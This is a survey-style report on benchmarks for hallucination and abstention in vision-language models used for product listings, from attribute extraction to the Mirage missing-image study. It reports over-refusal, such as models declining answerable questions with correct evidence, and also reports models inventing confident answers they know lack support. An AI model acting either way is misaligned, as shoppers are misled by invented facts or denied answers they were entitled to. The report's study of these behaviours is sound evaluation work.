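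Older research on extracting product attributes from text dealt with a simpler version of the problem. AVEQA (2020) treats the attribute name as a question and the product text as a passage to search. *Simple and Effective Knowledge-Driven Query Expansion for QA-Based Product Attribute Extraction* (2022) describes the model as returning the positions where the value begins and ends in the title. The model can pick the wrong words, but it can't output "polyester" unless the title contains it. Some titles don't contain the value, so such a system also needs a separate way to return nothing.

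MAVE, a large dataset from 2022, explicitly covers missing values. *eCeLLM* (2024) follows MAVE's procedure to build 4.8 million examples covering 683 attributes. It calls a product with an extracted value a positive sample and one without a negative sample. A model can give the correct value, a wrong value or no value for a positive sample, but any value it gives for a negative sample is wrong, and the right answer is to give none. According to *eCeLLM*, the earlier scoring formula did not evaluate negative samples, but its own does.

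Precision can be much lower when it includes listings that don't state the answer. Suppose 60 listings state a fabric and 40 do not. A model gives the right fabric for 50 of the 60, a wrong one for four and none for six, and it invents a fabric for 30 of the 40. On the 60 positive samples alone, 50 of its 54 answers are right, a precision of 93%. Over all 100 listings, 50 of its 84 answers are right, a precision of 60%.

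*eCeLLM* also accepts "bright yellow" where the recorded value is "yellow". This is reasonable for colours, but such a rule could accept "organic cotton" for "cotton" and miss an unsupported claim.

AmazonQA, a 2019 collection of shoppers' questions, includes some that the available product information cannot answer. *EcomMMU* (Ling, Du and colleagues, 2025) turns part of it into a task where the model only has to predict whether a question is answerable. The paper's two fine-tuned models reach F1 scores of 0.872 and 0.823, against 0.761 for Claude 3.5. However, the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about two-thirds of the questions are answerable, so a model that always predicted "answerable" would score 0.80. The model with 0.823 comes close to doing this, as it correctly labels 99% of the answerable questions but only about 17% of the unanswerable ones. Claude 3.5 correctly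 labels nearly half of the unanswerable ones, so despite its lower F1 it would suit a shop that wants to avoid invented answers better than that model.

### Consistent with itself, or with the photo?

An early standard for checking a product description was the list of attributes that the seller supplied. *Stick to Facts* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which was posted years after the research was done in about 2019, found that 48% of the descriptions from a then-leading system were unfaithful to that list. In the paper's illustration, the input is blue, high-waisted ZARA jeans, but the unfaithful description is of black, low-waisted jeans from UNIQLO.

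When the only input is a photo, a system can make its own list of the product's attributes. Singh (2025), in *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E-Commerce Text Listings from Images*, trained a model on 14,200 listings for women's clothing. The model first predicts attributes such as neck style and sleeve length from the photo, then adds them to the prompt for the part that writes the description. With this step, the hallucination rate fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

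That rate is the share of descriptions that contradict the model's own predicted attributes. Suppose the model wrongly predicts short sleeves for the striped shirt, which has long ones. A description with short sleeves then counts as faithful, and one with long sleeves counts as a hallucination. Singh acknowledges that the measure does not guarantee agreement with the photo. The predictions are also often wrong. Their macro F1, which averages over all the possible values, was only about 0.3.

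One of Singh's experiments shows how far the two kinds of agreement can diverge. When the model was not trained to predict attributes, the hallucination rate rose to 67%. Singh takes this as evidence that attribute prediction keeps the text factual. But the attribute F1 also fell to 0.017, so the test compared the descriptions with nearly meaningless predictions, and even a perfectly accurate description would have failed.

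A saree in the same study shows the blank-field problem. The model predicted "Unknown" for neck, sleeve length, fabric and several other attributes. A saree is a length of cloth, so it has no neckline, but it does have a fabric, which the seller describes as machine-washable georgette. The generated listing mentions pure cotton, a silk blend and dry cleaning. Singh calls this output factually true but lacking in fluency. The measure can miss an invented fabric when the prediction is "Unknown", because there is no predicted fabric for the text to contradict.

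The safer system also scored lower on ROUGE-L, a standard text score that measures overlap with the seller's wording. It scored 0.403 with the predicted attributes in the prompt, compared with 0.429 without them. Singh suggests that the less constrained model may invent details that happen to match the seller's text.

### Conflicting and incomplete evidence

The checks so far assume that the sources are relevant and agree with each other. *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Moratelli, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when they are irrelevant or contradict each other. The team, from Amazon and two universities, assembled 2,775 general-knowledge questions, most of them about a picture. Each question comes with passages or images that contain the answer, and with distractors, which are similar but don't contain it.

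They built the set in three steps:

1. They gave each question and its picture to four open models without any other evidence, and kept only the questions that all four got wrong. Together with the later checks, this left about 5% of the original pool.
2. They added distractors, from the original datasets or by searching for similar passages and images.
3. They discarded questions that all four models failed even with the right evidence, and removed any distractor that led a model to the right answer.

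Each model then answers under four conditions: with no added evidence, with the right evidence only, with a mixture, and with distractors only. The prompt tells it to rely on the evidence and to abstain if unsure. GPT-4o grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and agreed with human graders more than 92% of the time. Some of the results:

| Model | Right evidence: correct | Right evidence: abstains | Mixture: wrong answer | Distractors only: abstains |
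|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.1% | 41.7% | 8.5% | 88.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 42.6% | 47.1% | 14.9% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 26.3% | 20.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5 | 73.1% | 14.3% | 25.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0% | 5.1% | 49.5% | 13.7% |

The second column of figures is over-refusal and the last column is abstention recall, and the two rise and fall almost together. Claude Opus 4 declined 88% of the questions it should have declined, but also 42% of those for which it had exactly the right evidence. GPT-5 correctly answered far more of the questions for which it had the right evidence, but it also gave a wrong answer to about a third of the questions that had only distractors.

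Stricter instructions mostly moved models along the same trade-off between abstaining on distractors and answering accurately on mixed evidence. With the strictest prompt, Mistral's abstention on distractors rose from 58% to 98%, but its accuracy on mixed evidence fell from 58% to 9%. Claude Opus 4 changed much less, with abstention rising from 88% to 92% and accuracy falling from 38% to 32%. Accuracy also fell when the number of distractors rose from one to ten, from 42% to 27% for Claude and from 60% to 36% for Ovis2-16B, an open model.

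Moratelli and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, even when the model copied a claim from a distractor in its input. Their rates therefore combine invented claims with claims taken from the wrong source, and a shop needs different remedies for each.

They also varied whether the right evidence and the distractors were text or images, and concluded that misleading text overrides correct visual evidence. Their numbers support a weaker claim. These are the results when the right evidence was an image:

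| Model | Distractors | Correct | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Images | 35.3% | 50.8% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Text | 28.9% | 63.2% | 7.9% |
| Keye-1.5-8B | Images | 9.4% | 19.2% | 71.4% |
| Keye-1.5-8B | Text | 0.9% | 82.8% | 16.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | Images | 3.8% | 93.2% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | Text | 1.1% | 97.4% | 1.5% |

Adding misleading text made wrong answers less common in all three models, because they abstained more often. This suggests that the models were not relying on the misleading text. Accuracy was also low without any text. The more basic weakness seems to be in using images as evidence, since Claude Opus 4 answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when the right evidence was text, whatever the distractors were.

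All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the questions are not about products. A shopping system could have the same problem if it retrieves the description of a similar shirt along with the right one. But a conflict within one listing is different, because there may be no correct side. If the title includes "striped" and the photo shows checks, the seller may have mistyped the title or uploaded the wrong photo. The useful answer is to report the mismatch, but the benchmark has no category for that.

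Some shopping platforms now treat finding mismatches between a product's image and text as a separate task. *WeMM-Ecom* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models that Tencent runs in WeChat's shopping service. Their training data include listings with labelled inconsistencies between image and title, and the share of product data devoted to these and other listing checks rises from 6% to 18% in the second stage of training. When a question concerns one version of a product, such as the 250-gram bag of coffee rather than the 500-gram one, the data record which photo contains the answer, so a person can check the answer against that photo. The annotations also mark items that are absent from an image.

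### When more photos help

A listing usually has several photos, and one of them may show the care label. Ling and colleagues tested whether models benefit from them. Their benchmark has about 406,000 examples across eight tasks, including answering shoppers' questions, matching products to searches and predicting what a customer will buy next. They gave four models the text alone, the text with the main photo, or the text with all the photos. Accuracy on the general test set was:

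| Model | Text only | With main photo | With all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 48.8% | 55.1% | 34.9% |
| Phi-vision | 48.1% | 48.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 51.0% | 51.5% | 16.3% |
| Llava-interleave | 46.9% | 44.7% | 33.3% |

Only Claude 3.5 gained much from the main photo, and every model did worse with all the photos than with none. Ling and colleagues suggest that the extra images distract the models. Part of the drop may instead come from the scoring program, which counts replies it can't read as wrong. On the purchase-prediction task, 1,992 of Qwen's 2,000 replies were unreadable even with only the main photo. The models are also small or old by current standards.

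To find cases where a photo should matter, Ling and colleagues selected the examples that at least six of eight text-only models got wrong. Claude 3.5 improved from 17.5% to 26.1% on this subset when given the main photo. In a sample of 50, human annotators agreed in 84% of cases that the text was insufficient. However, text-only models may also fail because an example is hard, so their failure is an imperfect sign that the photo has the answer. Annotators found a third of the cases too complex to resolve. The selection also distorts the answerability task. About 92% of its questions in the subset are answerable, so always answering "answerable" would give an F1 of 0.96, higher than any model scored in the comparison.

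Nulli and colleagues object that the benchmark was built from text-only datasets, with photos added afterwards. They prefer to start with tasks that are about the image. Their objection is persuasive for tasks like purchase prediction, where it is hard to see how a photo of the product would determine the answer.

Ling and colleagues address this by choosing photos before the model answers. For each training photo, they compare a model's answer with and without it. A photo is labeled helpful if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and misleading if it does the reverse. A second model learns to predict these labels, and the system then uses at most one photo that is predicted to help. This beat using all the photos on nearly every task. But the labels depend on the model used to create them. A close-up of the care label would count as unhelpful if that model could not read it.

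### Checking a generated product photo

Shops also use AI to place a product in a new scene, for example to show the striped shirt in a café instead of on a hanger. For *VIGIL*, Wojciechowicz, Łubniewska and colleagues (2026) collected 1,269 such pictures of clothing, furniture, cosmetics, electronics and cars, all made with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Two people compared each picture with the original product photos, the intended background and the instructions, and a third resolved their disagreements. The reviewers found at least one error in 80.7% of the pictures.

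| Type of error | Example for the striped shirt | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Product's appearance | The collar changes shape | 574 |
| Position or instructions | The shirt is on the wrong chair | 402 |
| Physical realism | The shadow falls the wrong way | 330 |
| Background | A window disappears | 127 |
| Missing product | The shirt is not there | 69 |

The 80.7% overstates the risk to buyers because it includes errors that don't affect them, such as a café window disappearing from the picture. The serious errors are those in the product's appearance, because the customer receives something different from the picture. These were also the most common, but some are tiny. Among the cars, 67% of the changes to the product were distorted text on the licence plate.

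Wojciechowicz and colleagues also built an automatic checker. It picks out the products named in the instructions, finds them in the original and generated pictures, and matches them by visual similarity. A product without a match counts as missing. A vision-language model then compares each matched pair close up, and separate steps check the background, lighting and position.

The checker had to decide which of the five types of error each picture contained. Its macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the types) ranged from 0.30 for electronics to 0.51 for furniture. On clothing it scored 0.39, below Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.43 with a single prompt. When it also had to describe the specific errors that people had found, its score on clothing fell to 0.25. Logos, small print and fine texture cause much of the trouble, because a product that fills the original photo may take up only a small part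 of the new scene, where those details blur.

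## How do researchers test whether a model notices that a question cannot be answered?

To test abstention, researchers need questions that the source does not answer. Ordinary test sets contain few of these because their questions were written with answers in mind. Most researchers therefore make answerable questions unanswerable by covering part of the picture, changing the wording or swapping the image. The deflection benchmark described earlier makes questions unanswerable by supplying only irrelevant evidence. The method matters because a model can sometimes detect the alteration without working out whether the picture contains the answer.

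### Blurred photos and absurd questions

The best-known collection of naturally unanswerable questions is VizWiz, from 2018. Blind people took photos and asked questions about them, and some of the photos were too poor to show the answer. A blind shopper might photograph a shirt's care label to ask for the washing temperature and get only a blur. People don't always agree on whether a photo is readable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) took unanswerable examples from VizWiz only if at least seven of ten annotators had voted that the question was unanswerable.

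About 22% of the questions in TDIUC, a 2017 set of questions about images, are "absurd", meaning that they have nothing to do with the image. An example is asking for a dog's breed when the photo shows only a shirt. The correct answer to these questions is the keyword "doesnotapply". In *Beyond Task Performance*, Shukor, Rame and colleagues (2023) tested ten open models with 3 to 80 billion parameters on them. The models rarely abstained at first. Adding worked examples to the prompt, some of them absurd, helped considerably, but even the best model's score stayed low. These models are now very old. The absurd questions are also a limited test, because a missing dog is much easier to notice than a label that is in the photo but unreadable.

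### Why answerable questions have to be in the test

Researchers score abstention with the same measures that POPE uses for objects, applied to the decision to decline:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{unanswerable questions declined}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{unanswerable questions declined}}{\text{all questions declined}}$$

F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose four invented models each face 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions:

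| Model | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: declined | Answerable: correct | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0% | undefined | 0% |
| Selective | 60 | 10 | 76 | 60% | 86% | 71% |
| Cautious | 90 | 40 | 54 | 90% | 69% | 78% |
| Always declines | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 67% |

The model that always declines has perfect recall and an F1 close to the selective model's, although it is useless. The cautious model has the best F1 but gives 22 fewer correct answers than the selective model, so a shop would have to decide how many correct answers it is willing to lose to avoid one invented answer.

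As with POPE, precision and F1 depend on the mix of questions. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, the selective model's precision would fall from 86% to 40%. Recall and the over-refusal rate don't depend on the mix, so they are the most useful pair to report.

### Wrong options and wrong pictures

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, built MM-UPD, a test with 2,095 faulty questions of three kinds, from an existing set of multiple-choice questions about images. An original question might ask for the shirt's pattern and offer "striped", "checked", "plain" and "floral".

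- **Absent answer:** the list no longer includes "striped".
- **Incompatible answers:** the options come from some other question, such as a list of years.
- **Incompatible image:** the question and options stay the same, but the photo shows a beach.

In the first two cases, the photo still shows the stripes, so the question is answerable and only the options are wrong. A model that ignores the list and replies "striped" is therefore marked correct. These items test whether a model will reject a bad list, which matters to a shop whose catalogue form offers fixed values. The question itself is unanswerable only when the image is incompatible, because the image then lacks the necessary evidence.

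The main score is dual accuracy. Each faulty question has an intact partner, and a model gets credit only if it answers the intact one correctly and declines the faulty one. Always answering and always declining both score zero. The options also rotate through every position, and the model has to be right each time. These are some of the results for absent answers:

| Model | Accuracy on intact questions | Dual accuracy, no hint | With "None of the above" as an option | With an instruction to reject bad lists |
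|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (34B) | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 answered three-quarters of the intact questions correctly, but it almost never indicated that an answer was missing unless the prompt mentioned that possibility. LLaVA-NeXT did worse with the extra option, possibly because that version of the prompt also included an instruction to reply with only the option's letter. Miyai and colleagues had found in preliminary tests that this instruction makes abstention much less likely.

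A mismatch between question and picture is also easy to notice when the picture is chosen at random. In *TUBench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 50 questions that people had written to be unanswerable from a particular photo, then replaced the photos. GPT-4o recognised 60% of the questions as unanswerable with the original photo, 88% with a photo of a similar scene, and 98% with a random one. With the replacement photos, it only had to notice that the object in the question was missing.

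### Hiding the evidence

TUBench itself keeps the question close to the image. It has 1,151 unanswerable and 1,203 answerable questions about four kinds of picture:

| Picture | What makes the question unanswerable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photo | People write a question about a detail that the photo doesn't settle | "Do all the individuals participating in the ribbon-cutting wear black shoes?", when only two of five people's shoes are visible |
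| Computer code | The screenshot leaves out something that affects the output | Is the output "Hello"?, when the starting value of a variable is missing |
| Geometry diagram | The question omits a condition that the diagram doesn't supply | An angle to calculate, with one of the given facts removed |
| Table | A blank covers a necessary number | Which of two footballers took more shots, with one player's misses covered |

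The prompt offers "unanswerable" as a possible reply. Of the 28 models that He and colleagues tested in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, at 69.2%. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the best F1, 60.5%, but labelling every question unanswerable would have scored 65.4%. Later models are not uniformly better. He and Chen report an F1 of 72.6% for Qwen3-VL-Plus on the tables and 10.1% on the geometry questions.

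On the everyday photos, GPT-4o had the most trouble when the answer lay outside the frame. It was right on 36% of those questions, compared with 50% where an object blocked the view and 87% where the photo gave no indication of the answer, such as whether a street sign lights up at night. In one out-of-frame example, the photo shows three floors of a building and the question is whether it has fewer than five. Product photos often have this kind of gap, since a front view of a shirt doesn't show its back.

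A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Annotators read Gemini 1.5 Pro's explanations for 50 of the unanswerable questions and found that both the verdict and the explanation were correct for only 44%.

UNK-VQA, also from 2024, alters everyday photos and the questions about them. He and Chen report that its creators masked objects, copied and moved them, or made the surroundings misleading. The creators also added too much detail to some questions and removed necessary detail from others. Masking the shirt's collar, for example, would make "What type of collar is it?" unanswerable. In the multiple-choice version, models pick from three answers and an "unanswerable" option, so guessing would score about 25%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 18.7% and the older InstructBLIP-13B 18.4%, though any unreadable reply was marked wrong.

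The most varied set of alterations is in MM-AQA, which Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built with 22 different transformations. It has 553 science and engineering questions, most of which depend on a picture, and 1,526 about documents with several pages. Slightly under half are unanswerable. Some of the alterations, with the share of such questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined when the prompt strongly urged caution, are:

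| Source | Type of alteration | Example | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Rewritten question | It asks for a measurement that the picture can't give | 78.5% |
| Picture | Blurred, darkened or obstructed | A voltage to find in a heavily blurred circuit diagram | 43.3% |
| Picture | Masked or cropped | A part of the leg to identify, with black boxes over the drawing | 26.2% |
| Document | Evidence removed | One of two necessary pages is missing and the other is cut in half | 86.4% |
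| Document | Contradiction added | A note at the end conflicts with the question | 37.6% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when the gap is obvious, as with a missing page, but try to work around damaged or contradictory evidence. That fits the low figure for masked pictures. The figure for contradictions is harder to interpret because the document itself is intact. A model that follows the document and ignores the stray note may well give the original, correct answer, which the test marks wrong. Another transformation has a similar problem. It rewrites a question about a concrete foundation so that two ways of measuring are equally acceptable. A useful reply would give both results, but the expected answer is "I don't know".

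They also combine answers and abstentions into one correlation score, where random abstention scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 0.34, against an estimate of 0.83 for human experts. No experts took the test, however. The estimate is based on scores from other tests and on the assumption that experts would decline 98.5% of the unanswerable questions.

### Questions selected for difficulty

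For MoHoBench, Zhu and colleagues used unaltered images and had four models write questions of the types described earlier: missing context, false premises, subjective judgements and vague references. One subjective question asks whether a scene of elephants by the water evokes the interconnectedness of all living beings. The researchers then gave the questions to five strong models and kept only those that at least three attempted to answer. The final set has 12,158 questions about 2,334 images.

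In a 2025 test, 28 models declined an average of 21.3% of the questions. Llama-3.2-90B declined the most, at 55.3%, and QVQ-72B the fewest, at 7.4%, although the two are similar in size. Phi-3.5-Vision, with only 4.2 billion parameters, declined 30%. A judge model classified the replies, counting indirect ones such as "This is a complex question" as declining.

The 21.3% average does not estimate how often models decline unanswerable questions in general, because the selection removed most of the questions that strong models decline. The average also depends on counting answers to subjective questions as failures. A third of the questions are subjective, and most models declined fewer than 5% of those. Calling the shirt stylish counts as much as inventing a washing temperature, though it would mislead a buyer much less. Finally, MoHoBench measures abstention recall but cannot detect over-refusal,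 because every question is unanswerable and a model that always declined would score 100%.

MM-AQA selects questions in the opposite way to MoHoBench. Two models inspect each altered question, which is kept if both judge it unanswerable and dropped if both can answer it. This removes faulty items, but it also favours questions that a model can recognise as unanswerable when asked to check. Abstention rates from MoHoBench and MM-AQA are therefore not comparable.

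### Cues that give away the label

A model could do well on some of these tests without comparing the question with the image. To look for such shortcuts, He and Chen trained a probe (a small classifier) on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probe had to predict whether a question was unanswerable when the model had received only the text (the question and any answer options) or only the image. If neither input alone is enough to predict the label, accuracy should be close to 50%.

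| Test | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD: absent answer | 99.8% | 57.4% |
| MM-UPD: incompatible answers | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| MM-UPD: incompatible image | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| TUBench: everyday photos | 77.9% | 50.1% |
| TUBench: geometry | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| TUBench: tables | 50.0% | 99.7% |
| UNK-VQA | 54.0% | 52.6% |

The cue is clearest in the tables, where a blank patch appears only in the unanswerable versions, so the probe can identify them without using the question. In the everyday photos, the cue is the question's wording. "Are there any novels in the TV stand cabinet?" sounds like a question about something hard to see, unlike "Are there at least two windows in the room?"

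The text-only probe was right 90.2% of the time on MM-UPD as a whole, but this is less damaging than it sounds. With incompatible answers, the model is supposed to notice a mismatch between the question and the options, which are both in the text. With absent answers, there probably is a real shortcut, because the faulty list is one option shorter. The incompatible images are the only part where evidence is missing. The text doesn't help the probe there, since each question appears once with the right picture and once with a wrong one, although the picture does leak some information.

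A probe can show that a cue exists, such as a blank patch, but not that models use it. TUBench had already tested this by covering irrelevant numbers in 168 answerable tables. The commercial models tested did about as well on these as on the untouched versions, so they were evidently not treating every blank patch as a sign to abstain. But a model trained on such tables could easily learn to do so, and its high score would then not show how well it handles real tables.

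He and Chen designed their own test, VAD-R, to remove these cues. They made it in three steps:

1. Qwen3.5-122B wrote questions about unedited photos, with an explanation for each. After a first quality check, 30,386 questions remained.
2. A probe that saw only the question estimated the probability $p$ of the correct label, answerable or unanswerable. The researchers scored each question by the loss, $-\ln p$, and kept roughly the third with the highest loss. If the wording gives the label away and $p$ is 0.95, the loss is 0.05 and the question goes. If $p$ is 0.3, the loss is 1.20 and the question is likely to stay. This left 8,357 questions, 4,066 of them labelled unanswerable.
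3. Qwen3.6-27B compared each of the 4,066 with its photo and approved 926. The researchers added an equal number of answerable questions, for a total of 1,852, and set 300 aside for testing.

One question asks for the number on a blue billboard that is in the photo but too far away to read. On the finished test set, the probe scored 48.2% from the question and 47.6% from the image.

Some of that success follows from the test's design, because the filter and the final check used hidden states from the same model. Another model might detect cues that this one misses. The final probe was also trained on only 300 questions, compared with more than 15,000 for MM-UPD, so it could have missed a subtle pattern.

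More than three-quarters of the supposedly unanswerable questions failed the third step, probably in part because a question with the wrong label also looks hard to predict. A human expert later checked 100 test questions and found 93 correct, six wrong and one borderline.

The unanswerable questions in VAD-R also have a narrow range of causes. In about half, the relevant detail is too small or blurred, and in 44% it is hidden or otherwise not visible (a question can have several causes). Only 16 of the 926 need information from outside the picture, such as which other colours a shop stocks.

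### When the prompt mentions abstaining

Most of these tests include a hint that the question may be unanswerable, which customers rarely give. MM-UPD has a version without a hint, although He and Chen list it among the tests that provide one. They used VAD-R to compare models' responses with and without a hint. Without it, the model received only the photo and the question, and Qwen3.6-27B judged whether the reply declined for lack of evidence. With it, the prompt began "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" and the model had to say yes or no.

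With the question alone, eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and three closed ones declined 16.3%. When asked to judge, they caught 78.0% and 94.9%. The last column shows how often they wrongly rejected an answerable question:

| Model | Question alone: unanswerable declined | Asked to judge: unanswerable caught | Asked to judge: answerable rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
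| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |

Part of the gap is just a greater readiness to say no. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught nearly every unanswerable question, but it also rejected most of the answerable ones, so its verdicts would be of little use to a shop. This can't explain the results for GPT-5.4 mini or Qwen3.8-27B, which were right about 90% of the time on both kinds of question. Those models can usually tell that the evidence is missing, and yet they answer anyway. (He and Chen also found the distinction in the hidden states of two smaller models.)

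The high scores for judging may still be somewhat inflated. Qwen3.6-27B had approved the unanswerable questions, so it was likely to agree with those labels later. The closed models are also the smaller versions in their families, and the flagship models might behave differently.

The gap between recognizing unanswerable questions and declining to answer them depends on the kind of question. On counting questions, Qwen3.6-27B recognized 96.8% of the unanswerable ones when asked to judge whether they could be answered, but declined only 12.7% when not asked to judge. On questions about where things are, it recognized all of the unanswerable ones when asked and declined 70.8% without any hint.

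Larger models show a similar pattern on MM-AQA. With a normal prompt that didn't mention abstaining, GPT-5 declined to answer 4.9% of the unanswerable picture questions and 2.0% of the document questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues then added a warning that mistakes would send the user to prison, and told the model to say "I Don't Know" if unsure. GPT-5's rates rose to 37.2% and 53.5%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 68.3% to 61.8% for pictures and from 62.9% to 61.2% for documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 1.2% to about 42% on pictures and from 17.0% to 71.2% on documents, and lost one to three points of accuracy. Because the warning and the permission to abstain were added together, the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference.

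If a shop runs its own assistant and tells the model in the prompt that it may abstain, test results with that permission are the better guide to how the model will behave. If the shop passes customers' questions straight to the model, results without it are the better guide. In either case, the shop would need to run the test with its own wording and include answerable questions, because the same prompt change led GPT-5.4 mini to stop answering a tenth of the answerable questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop answering more than half.

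## Does the model answer from the image or from what the words suggest?

Many models answer a question about a photo even when the photo doesn't give enough information, although they can identify this problem when asked. Such an answer may come from the wording of the question. For example, "What fabric is this kurta?" makes some answers more likely than others before the model processes the photo. Researchers call the answer favoured by the wording a language prior.

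### Right four times in five

Suppose 80% of kurtas are cotton, and a shop has 100 kurta listings that neither show nor state the fibre. A model that always answers "cotton" will be right about 80 times, even though nothing in the listings supports any of its answers. If the shop checks the answers against its suppliers' records, it will find an accuracy of about 80%, but it can't tell from that figure that the photos made no difference.

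A model can reasonably start from a prior as long as the photo can still change its answer. For example, a fabric might have 4 to 1 odds of being cotton before the model sees the photo. If the photo shows a sheen that is eight times as common on other fabrics as on cotton, the odds become 4 to 8, and the probability of cotton falls from 80% to 33%. A model that still answers "cotton" is giving the photo too little weight.

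In 2017, Goyal, Khot and colleagues used this idea to build VQA v2, a collection of questions about photos. They took questions from an earlier collection and had people choose a second, similar photo for which the answer was different. A model that relies on the wording gives the same answer for both photos, so it can be right about only one. If a shop paired each cotton kurta with a similar one in another fabric, the model that always says "cotton" would be right about half the kurtas but never about both in a pair. The leading models of the time did significantly worse on the balanced collection.

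### Questions about missing pictures

A more drastic test removes the image. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that refer to a picture and sent them to models without one. The questions cover 20 categories, from chest X-rays to handwriting. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage, the study's term for a confident answer about a picture the model never received.

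The mirage rate averaged more than 60% across models that included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The replies were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations, which they define as invented details within an otherwise valid task. Under the broader definition of hallucination, a mirage is an extreme case, because there is no source to support any of it.

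Small changes to the prompt made the behaviour more common. With the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. Both additions imply that an image is there, so the model has to contradict the prompt to report that it is missing. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' chat apps than through the API, the interface that other software uses, but the attachment line largely removed that advantage. If a shop's software sends every listing with a fixed prompt such as "Describe the attached photo" and a photo fails to load, the shop may receive a description of a garment that the model made up.

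The exact rates are less certain than the behaviour itself. The judge received the reply but not the question, and the study describes no comparison of the judge's decisions with human ones. A reply that declined to answer for another reason, such as medical caution, could count as a mirage if it didn't mention the missing image.

In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, including a skin mole and a heart trace, without supplying the images. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including melanoma and heart attacks that would need urgent treatment. The wording may partly explain this, because people who ask for a diagnosis of a mole are often worried about it, and such moles are more likely to be diseased than moles in general.

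### High scores without images

The same study tested how well models do on standard benchmarks when the images are missing. It defines a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

Four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average over six benchmarks, three medical and three general. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

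Guessing accounts for some of this. The VQA-RAD benchmark, for example, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that gets 75% right with the scans and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%, even though it has learned nothing from the wording. The prompts also required an answer in a fixed format, and those for the multiple-choice tests said that the models "MUST select exactly one answer". The scores therefore measure how much of a benchmark a model can answer without its images, but not how readily it would invent an image if it were free to decline.

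For three of the benchmarks, the study gives enough detail to work out the accuracy of three models. Each cell shows accuracy without images, then with them:

| Benchmark | Random guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
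| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

All three models did much better than chance without images, so the questions clearly contain clues to the answers. But Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest accuracy without images and the highest with them on every benchmark. On the first two, its gain from images was larger than its accuracy without them. This conflicts with the study's statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images in every case, unless the counts come from a different run.

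Some of the models' success probably comes from familiarity with the tests. The prompts named the benchmark, and Asadi and colleagues found that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy when it was given no images. They suggest that models have learned patterns from public copies of these datasets.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On unseen test questions, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

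This result strongly suggests that many of ReXVQA's answers can be guessed from the wording of the questions and options. It is weak evidence about how the other models work, because the small model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind and the radiologists had no such practice. Training a second model on the same questions with the images included would better measure what the X-rays contribute.

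### Reactions to the study

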